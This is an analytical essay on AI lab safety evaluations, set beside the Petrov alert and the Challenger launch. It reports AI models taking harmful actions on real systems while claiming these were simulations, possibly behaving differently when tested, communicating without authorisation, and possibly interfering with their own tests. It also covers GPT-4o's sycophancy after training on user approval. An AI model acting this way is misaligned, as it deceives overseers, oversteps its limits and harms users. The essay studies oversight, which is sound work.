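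Tests can understate or overstate the real hazard. The cybersecurity audits missed a hazard, but the virology tests may exaggerate one. A model that can solve a virology problem on paper may not be able to guide a beginner through the practical work.

Evaluation awareness can also make a harmful test result weaker evidence of real risk, if the model acted only because it thought nothing was real. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results mean for real systems.

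The original incident is a reason not to dismiss such results, because Mythos 5 also wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation when the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the history, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

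Anthropic at first accepted the model's explanation. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude's reasoning kept referring to a simulation. An operational failure had occurred, just as a seal had leaked at Macondo, but it did not explain everything that happened. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own words.

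### When nobody was measuring

A lack of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor is running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse covered no traffic on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so staff had no list of suspicious requests. The A330's stall warning had a similar weakness, because the conditions that made the stall worse also silenced the alarm.

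After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the users had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

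This is fairly good evidence that the flagged transcripts were harmless. To estimate what Sonnet 5 had missed, staff would also need to read some of the transcripts it did not flag. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, but also concluded that other gaps were now more likely. It raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

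Anthropic's review of the cybersecurity incidents initially missed one. It had found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It used AI agents to save time, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and then found a fourth incident, from January.

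Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time. The same outside company had built all the tests, so the four incidents were alike in some ways and are a poor guide to how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

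People may notice a problem before a formal search finds it. The US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, a testing company, had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and complained that its first reply did not answer. Separately, he said that an internal team at OpenAI saw models communicating without authorisation in late May but did not escalate its significance. If he is right, better detection alone would not have solved OpenAI's problem.

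### Agreeing with the answer but doubting the method

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low, from very low in February. The Next Web reports that Anthropic did this to reflect uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff disagreed about the change.

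Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the rating on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

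If a method would produce a rating of "low" whether the risk was low or high, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the rating is little evidence that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues had another reason to agree with Anthropic, but that reason will hold only while the models remain limited. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its assessment, that models might be better at acting covertly than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

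METR's review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict, agreeing that the risk was low but finding it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

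### How the tests compare with an attitude indicator

Pilots can defer to an attitude indicator partly because their sense of balance can't detect a steady turn. Staff at an AI lab can similarly miss rare behaviour. An engineer who exchanges 200 messages with a model every working day would need about four years, on average, to see something that happens once in 200,000 messages. The engineer's feeling that the model is safe should not count against a test that found such behaviour. But staff can see more common problems for themselves, so a clean test result is a poor reason to dismiss their unease about something they have observed.

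An attitude indicator shows a pilot the hazard itself, the bank of the wings. Among AI labs' tests, cybersecurity tests come closest to this, because breaking into a practice system takes much the same skill as breaking into a real one. The virology tasks are less direct, since a weapon also requires materials, practical skill and a person who intends to use it. Alignment audits depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere, which is hard to confirm because the model may detect that it is being tested.

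AI labs' tests get fewer independent checks than the instruments in a cockpit. Before Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) assessed its ability to do AI research. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An outside reviewer can catch poor reasoning this way, but any fault in the scores may carry over into the reviewer's conclusions. Claude also does much of the work of checking other Claude models, and models from the same developer tend to make similar mistakes.

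Anthropic concludes that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It cites four lines of evidence, each of which shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify the stronger conclusion only if no single cause, such as a model's ability to recognise tests, could undermine several of them.

AI labs also get feedback much more slowly than pilots do. Pilots usually discover a faulty reading within seconds, but Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident and eleven to find that its filters were off.

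## How has Anthropic weighed measurements against staff judgement on automated AI research?

Anthropic relied on automated tests until its models passed most of them, then mainly on a staff survey, and later on how fast its models were improving. Staff judgement mattered throughout because someone had to decide what was causing the improvement and whether it met the company's threshold. METR has examined this reasoning several times in 2026, mostly accepting Anthropic's conclusions but criticising the evidence for them.

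### What the threshold was for

A model that can do AI research could help build a more capable successor. In its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it is concerned that AI progress might become too fast for its methods of assessing and reducing risk, and that a model that can do AI research may soon be able to do other dangerous research without much human help.

At the time, a model would cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of a remote junior researcher at Anthropic. Doing most of the short tasks would not be enough, because the model would also have to manage long projects reliably.

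If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to protect it against theft to a standard that Opus 4.6 already met. The company also had to publish a case explaining the risks from a model with misaligned goals and how it had reduced those risks.

### When the tests ran out

Anthropic had built several tests to show that a model was not yet close to the threshold. Opus 4.6 passed most of them:

| Task | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4.6 |
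|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times, or 427 times with experimental tools |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Complete scaled-down research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex checks | 66% |
| Forecast a series of numbers, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |

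These tests are more informative when a model fails. A model that can't finish a small research project is clearly not ready to replace a researcher, but a model that finishes one may still be unable to do the whole job. The high scores were only weak evidence that a model could replace a researcher, but Anthropic could no longer cite low scores as evidence that it couldn't. Anthropic decided that most of the tests were no longer useful.

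The result for low-level code was a stronger sign. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 exceeded that speed-up only with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. Anthropic concluded that existing tools might be limiting the model more than any lack of ability.

Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results, often under time pressure. The company did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with its own tests this way.

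### Sixteen members of staff

With most of the tests saturated, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already replace one.

Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given seemingly inconsistent answers, such as saying the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

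There was good reason to question contradictory answers, but contacting only people who had given high answers could only lower the count. Someone who had answered "unlikely" after misreading the question would not have had the same chance to correct their answer.

Some staff also said the model could finish a week of entry-level work in under a day with some human guidance. Others said it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases, and struggled to change its plans when it learned something new. Anthropic's records of staff use supported these criticisms, since the model had failed many real tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

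These descriptions are probably more reliable than the answers to the main question, because staff had seen the model lose track of code but had to guess what it could do after three more months of work on its tools. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

Anthropic surveyed some people who were not heavy users of the model, because heavy users might have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. But people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. Anthropic acknowledged both problems and said it wanted to survey a wider range of staff.

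### METR's objections to the survey

Anthropic relied on the same survey in its February risk report, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. In a May review of the report's argument, METR (2026) agreed with the rating but said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* details the problems with the survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded unanimous agreement that the model was unlikely to qualify. Yet a 40% chance could easily justify a precaution. For example, if missing the danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act at a probability of about 5%.

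METR also learned that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among those who did not think the model met the threshold. METR wrote that a more accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR removed this criticism from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

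The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its opening line described it as one of the main inputs for deciding whether to rule the threshold in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do. It also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

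METR was also sceptical of the staff's estimates themselves, partly because the developers in its own trial had misjudged how much AI helped them.

METR also objected to the threshold itself, because AI could greatly accelerate research without completely replacing anyone, for instance by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the direction. Even if all 16 staff were right that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher, that would not have ruled out this kind of acceleration.

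METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because the model had been public for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. Anthropic did not have this public record when it decided to release the model, and it would have even less evidence of this kind for a model that it used only internally.

METR recommended that future surveys have more participants, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking direct signs of faster research, including how efficiently new methods use computing power.

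Anthropic's precautions depended less on the survey than readers of METR's criticisms might think. Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so it published a sabotage risk report that met the standard required for a model that had. Even if the survey had been wrong, Opus 4.6 would still have had the main safeguards.

### A faster trend and a harmless explanation

By April, Anthropic was using a different threshold, which a model would cross if it compressed two years of AI progress into one. This threshold covers METR's example of AI that speeds up research without replacing everyone. Anthropic can measure how quickly its models improve with its composite index. But the index can't show why they improve, so the company also has to judge how much of any acceleration comes from AI.

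This problem arose with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April and offered only to selected partners. The model's gains were above the previous trend. Anthropic attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic's evidence included another staff survey and examples of the model falling short of its own researchers.

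Like the crew at Macondo, Anthropic had an abnormal reading and a harmless explanation. Its explanation was more credible than the crew's, because a new training method can improve a model without any help from AI. One way to test the explanation was to track later progress, which should have returned to its earlier pace if a single advance had caused the jump, but stayed fast or become faster if AI was speeding up research.

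In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was well below the level of the company's engineers and on the expected trendline, and METR's tests were consistent with this. Being on the trendline is reassuring only if the line shows a safe rate of progress. A model can match expectations because the company has come to expect faster progress.

Anthropic revised its policy again in July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the new threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than growth in computing power or other resources. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

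In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

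METR read both the public and private versions. It calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but the public wording made an uncertain reading close to the threshold sound like a pass.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the risk report as a whole. He argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. A company can reasonably accept an objection and keep its conclusion if the objection is minor or other evidence outweighs it, but it should then explain why or at least express less confidence.

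In September Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, this time for Claude Mythos 5.1, partly because the model was still well below the company's human researchers and engineers. That comparison is less useful for judging whether AI has doubled the pace of research than for judging whether it could replace the staff, since a tool can make people much faster without being able to do their jobs.

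### METR's November assessment

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

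The main measurement was Anthropic's capability index, which METR analysed in several ways:

| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

According to METR, the lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was nearer 1.3 or 3.

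Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) He thinks this argument fails once the unreleased models are included. That is evidence against the April jump being a single event, though not necessarily against Anthropic's account of what caused it.

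METR partly supported Anthropic's account. It thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not responsible. But it guessed that AI now accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. So Anthropic may have been right about the cause in April, even if the same explanation would be wrong in November.

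The 80% estimate is a judgement that outsiders can't check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was trying to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a real safety concern as well as a commercial one.

METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The public cannot see this evidence, so it has to trust METR's judgement about it.

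METR disclosed several facts that help readers decide how far to trust it. It accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research.

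METR's assessment is independent of Anthropic's management, but it used the same index and much of the same data as Anthropic's own, so their similar estimates don't rule out a shared fault. The index also consists of tasks with clear answers, and many of its tests are close to saturation. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, a broader claim than METR's measurements cover.

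### Were people surprised by the result?

Mowshowitz argues that AI companies had already been telling the public that progress was accelerating, and that anyone who changed their view a lot after reading METR's assessment had probably made a mistake earlier. The system card for one other Claude model had already put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and the card for another had put it at about 1.7.

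According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR's main estimate is well above Greenblatt's range, though METR said a speed-up as low as 1.3 times would not surprise it.

Mowshowitz's expectation fits the measurement better, but one result is weak evidence of whose intuition is more reliable. METR's staff changed their minds, which is more informative. If they had expected little acceleration and interpreted ambiguous data wishfully, they would probably have arrived at a lower number.

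Cotra estimated how much AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers to double the company's overall progress. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. To reach a total of four with no change in the growth of compute, better methods would have to contribute three units. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times the old rate.
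2. Researchers need computing power for experiments to find better methods. If this and their own labour matter equally, and only labour changes, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. To double or triple the rate, AI would have to multiply labour by 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the multiplier has to keep rising to maintain the pace. Cotra suggests that it may now be about 10.

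Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This matches her estimate, but the match doesn't confirm either figure, because she calls her estimate very uncertain and the staff's reports are the kind of evidence that METR distrusted in February. Her calculation also depends heavily on its starting point. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps give a multiplier of about 3.

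### What people disagree about

Anthropic's and METR's estimates are nearly the same. Anthropic's private estimate in August was just under 2, and METR's main estimate in November was 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The true figure could therefore be above or below 2. Harder tests and a better explanation of the lower figure for all developers would help.

The cause of the acceleration is much less certain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". It listed closer automation as a reason the true acceleration might be higher than its estimate, and an unusually slow historical rate as a reason it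 might be lower.

Some of the disagreement is about the threshold's wording. If AI alone must double the pace, METR's figures suggest Anthropic has not reached the threshold. If overall progress must double and AI need only be a plausible cause, the same figures suggest it is very close to the threshold or past it. Cotra reads the policy the second way and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

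The policy's baseline is also open to interpretation. It is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, METR's baseline may be too fast and its estimate of the acceleration too low. The estimate is too high for the policy's purposes if progress was faster in some earlier period.

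Anthropic's own statements in November were cautious. In an amended filing for its planned share offering, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It then judged that Claude Fable 5.2, introduced on 9 November, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and METR's estimate is too uncertain to prove either wrong. METR also assessed a year of progress across the company, including unreleased models, whereas Anthropic judged one model.

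A policy that named the index, the baseline period and the models to count would prevent much of the argument over wording. It would not settle how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and the public can't judge that while most of the best evidence is secret. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but wants Congress to obtain the full version.

Progress that is 1.97 times as fast is about as dangerous as progress that is twice as fast. A precaution that is worthwhile at 2 is almost as worthwhile at 1.9, especially when the true figure could easily be higher.

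## When was unease right and the measurement wrong?

Unease has been right when people with relevant experience noticed something that a measurement did not cover. In 2025, testers at OpenAI felt something was off about a chatbot update that had done well in its tests. In 1986, rocket engineers feared a cold launch although their figures seemed to show no pattern. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, faced the reverse problem in 1983 when he doubted an instrument's warning. All three cases are well known because the doubters were right, so they are a poor guide to how often doubters are right.

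### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry. The chatbot offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

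This behaviour is called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the pursuit of human approval, in which a model may exploit the quirks of the people who rate its answers instead of giving better ones.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Before a release, the company runs automated "offline" tests on fixed sets of questions, and safety tests that mostly concern harm by malicious users. It then runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. Experienced staff also spend a lot of time talking to each new model, in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".

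OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and trial users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly listed sycophancy as a concern in the hands-on testing, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the users' reaction, and later described this as "the wrong call".

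The users' reaction was weak evidence because OpenAI had also used their approval to train the model. During this training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people may give a thumbs-up simply because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

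The A/B test then measured approval again, partly through the same buttons. A more helpful model and a more flattering one would both have done well, so a good result could not distinguish between them. The test was also short, and flattery can please someone today but harm them over the following months. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

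The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the vibe checks (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025, a blog post named after OpenAI's). His criticism of this launch is fair, but trusting vibe checks over tests would be a good general rule only if testers' doubts were usually justified. In its account, OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

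OpenAI could have checked the testers' concern with a new measurement. They had pointed to the model's tone, so staff could have given the old and new versions the same messages from people who were angry, distressed or excited about a bad plan, and compared the answers. After the launch, two days of monitoring made the problem clear. Postponing a routine update for a few days would have been a small drawback, given that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

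### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a flawed personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was people's impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy to its release tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early, and publish the known limitations of each update.

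The sycophancy test appeared that August in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower "thinking" version 0.040. In early trials with real users, the main model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying ones.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which brings back part of the original problem because the model may learn to avoid only the flattery that the score detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that making blatant flattery subtler is a large improvement for now, but warns that people may eventually stop noticing the flattery. The figures from real users are a better check than the offline scores because they don't depend on a fixed set of messages. But if OpenAI graded both in a similar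 way, both could miss the same subtle flattery.

Later publications cover more kinds of behaviour. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance, which the company had described in August as hard to measure. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards when users were in distress. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a later OpenAI system card, estimates how often a model would break the company's content rules in realistic conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that these estimates are imperfect, but says that its earlier research could predict whether a model would cause a very large increase in violations. This could catch a sudden change like the one in April 2025 if someone has already decided to measure the behaviour.

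These scores are good evidence that OpenAI now measures what it missed. Its promise to block a launch because of people's impressions is harder to verify, since it matters most for problems that don't have a score yet.

### Five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*). According to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), hardliners in the Kremlin were increasingly convinced that the United States was about to attack.

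The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov's orders were to pass such a warning up the chain of command, RFE/RL reports, but he decided it was a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight on high clouds.

He later gave several reasons for his decision. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* identifies the small number of missiles as the main one, since he expected a real attack to be a huge barrage that would cripple the Soviet Union. *Stanislav Petrov*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, adds that he did not fully trust the new system and thought the alert had passed its 30 layers of verification too quickly. Ground-based radar had also detected no missiles.

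The number of missiles was strong evidence against a planned first strike. A fault could easily produce five false launches, while a country trying to destroy its enemy's weapons would hardly ever fire only five missiles. But this reasoning relied on what Petrov had learned about American strategy, and it could not rule out an accidental launch of a few missiles.

The radar was an independent check, much like the turn needle for a pilot who doubts the attitude indicator. It could not have detected real missiles until some minutes after their launch, so the absence of a detection meant little at first but became better evidence once that time had passed. History Hit's *Stanislav Petrov* says that radar operators told Petrov they had not detected any missiles.

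Petrov also told an interviewer, "I had a funny feeling in my gut". We can't tell how much of his reasoning came before that feeling and how much he worked out later. But most of the reasons he gave are cross-checks that compared the warning with what else should have been true if missiles were on their way. The intuitive part was his willingness to decide before the checks were complete. In a 2013 interview he said he had never been sure the alarm was false.

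Luck helped him in at least two ways. The fault happened to produce false reports of five launches, and if it had produced several hundred, he would have lost his main reason for doubt. He also happened to be on duty that night. He thought his civilian training had helped him, so an officer with a more military background might have passed the warning on. Even then, nuclear war was not certain, because his superiors could also have waited for the radar.

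His distrust of the new system is the least reassuring of his reasons. He would have felt it just as strongly during a real attack, and operators who dismiss correct alarms often give the same reason.

Petrov's decision is also a poor model for people deciding whether to keep a warning to themselves. Passing on a warning, along with the reasons to doubt it, is usually harmless. In his case, the next step could have been approval for a nuclear counterstrike, so a false alarm could have been as disastrous as missing a real attack.

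### A cold morning in Florida

The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's two booster rockets. Each booster consisted of stacked segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. When the rocket ignited, the pressure inside opened a small gap in each joint, and the rubber had to fill it within a fraction of a second. If hot gas got past both rings, it could destroy the shuttle.

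Rubber stiffens in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared the effect to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. He had inspected the boosters from a launch in January 1985, when the rings were at about 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Hot gas had passed the first ring and blackened the grease behind it.

The forecast for Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986 was 26–29°F. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers explained their concern to NASA in a conference call, and the company recommended not launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F.

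NASA's managers objected. One said he was appalled, and another argued that a 53°F limit might delay the next launch until April. Someone also pointed out that gas had leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes Boisjoly's testimony about being asked to put numbers on his fears. "I couldn't quantify it," he said, but he knew that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

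Thiokol's managers then left the call for about half an hour. One of them asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his recommendation. He later testified that he and his colleagues had ended up trying to prove to NASA that the motor would fail, although they normally had to show it was ready. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that the company had found the evidence on temperature "inconclusive" and therefore recommended a launch. A joint in the right-hand booster failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

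An inconclusive result was a poor reason to launch. Nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, because earlier flights with damaged seals had come back safely. But if the cold had raised the chance of losing the shuttle to even 5%, waiting for a warmer day would have been well worth it. NASA's worry about having to wait until April applied to a permanent limit of 53°F, but that night it only had to decide about one morning.

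The evidence at the time was mixed. In a bench test of the rubber, a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F, which supported the engineers. But the seals had held in four ground test firings at 47–50°F. NASA also had two tests at 30°F in which a ring had worked, though not in a real joint.

### The flights they left out

The managers did look for a link between temperature and damage, but they compared only the flights on which seals had been damaged. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. The Rogers Commission then added the flights without damage:

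| Temperature of the seals | Flights | Flights with seal damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the investigators chose the dividing line after seeing the results. Even so, every flight in the colder group had damage, compared with 15% of the others, and Challenger's launch would be far colder than any of them. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis before the accident.

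Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, later argued that the engineers could have stopped the launch with one clear graph. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers did not have the temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for them in September 1985, along with other data, but never received them. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough. At the January 1985 launch the air was 64°F, but the seals were about 11 degrees colder after several days of freezing weather.

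Boisjoly had an obvious interest in this argument, but it helps explain why the engineers' case looked so weak. They had calculated seal temperatures for only two of the flights with gas leaks, at 53°F and 75°F, so the warmer flight looked like a counterexample to NASA. The engineers judged the leak on that flight to be less severe. Its grease was light grey rather than black, and the mark extended 30–40 degrees around the joint, compared with 80 and 110 degrees on the two joints from the colder flight.

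Robison and colleagues also suggest that the engineers believed no shuttle should fly until someone had found the cause of the leaks. NASA had decided the previous August to keep flying while Thiokol worked on a new design, so the engineers proposed the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown as the minimum for launch. The temperature limit that NASA attacked therefore only roughly expressed a broader worry.

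### What the three cases have in common

In each case, the unease pointed to a gap in the measurement that someone could have checked:

| Case | Who was uneasy | What the measurement left out | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Staff who regularly tested new models | Sycophancy | Compare how the old and new versions answer people who want approval |
| Soviet alert | An officer who had learned what a US attack should look like | Confirmation from a different kind of sensor | Wait a few minutes for the radar |
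| Challenger | Engineers who knew the seals and had inspected used ones | Flights without damage | Find the missing temperatures, or wait for a warmer day |

None of these people had experienced the disaster they feared. Petrov had never seen a nuclear attack, and no shuttle had been lost. They knew what normal looked like, so they could tell that something had changed, as a ward nurse can. Knowing what is normal doesn't make someone good at estimating how likely a disaster is, which is one reason Boisjoly could not answer NASA's question.

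The engineers had seen soot and tested rubber, so their unease was based on evidence of the hazard, unlike a pilot's feeling of being level in cloud.

The unease was also more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding what to do. If OpenAI's staff had compared the two versions and found no difference in tone, they could have launched with more confidence. If the engineers had added the missing temperatures and found as much damage on warm flights as on cold ones, they would have had less reason to single out the cold.

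### The hunches nobody remembers

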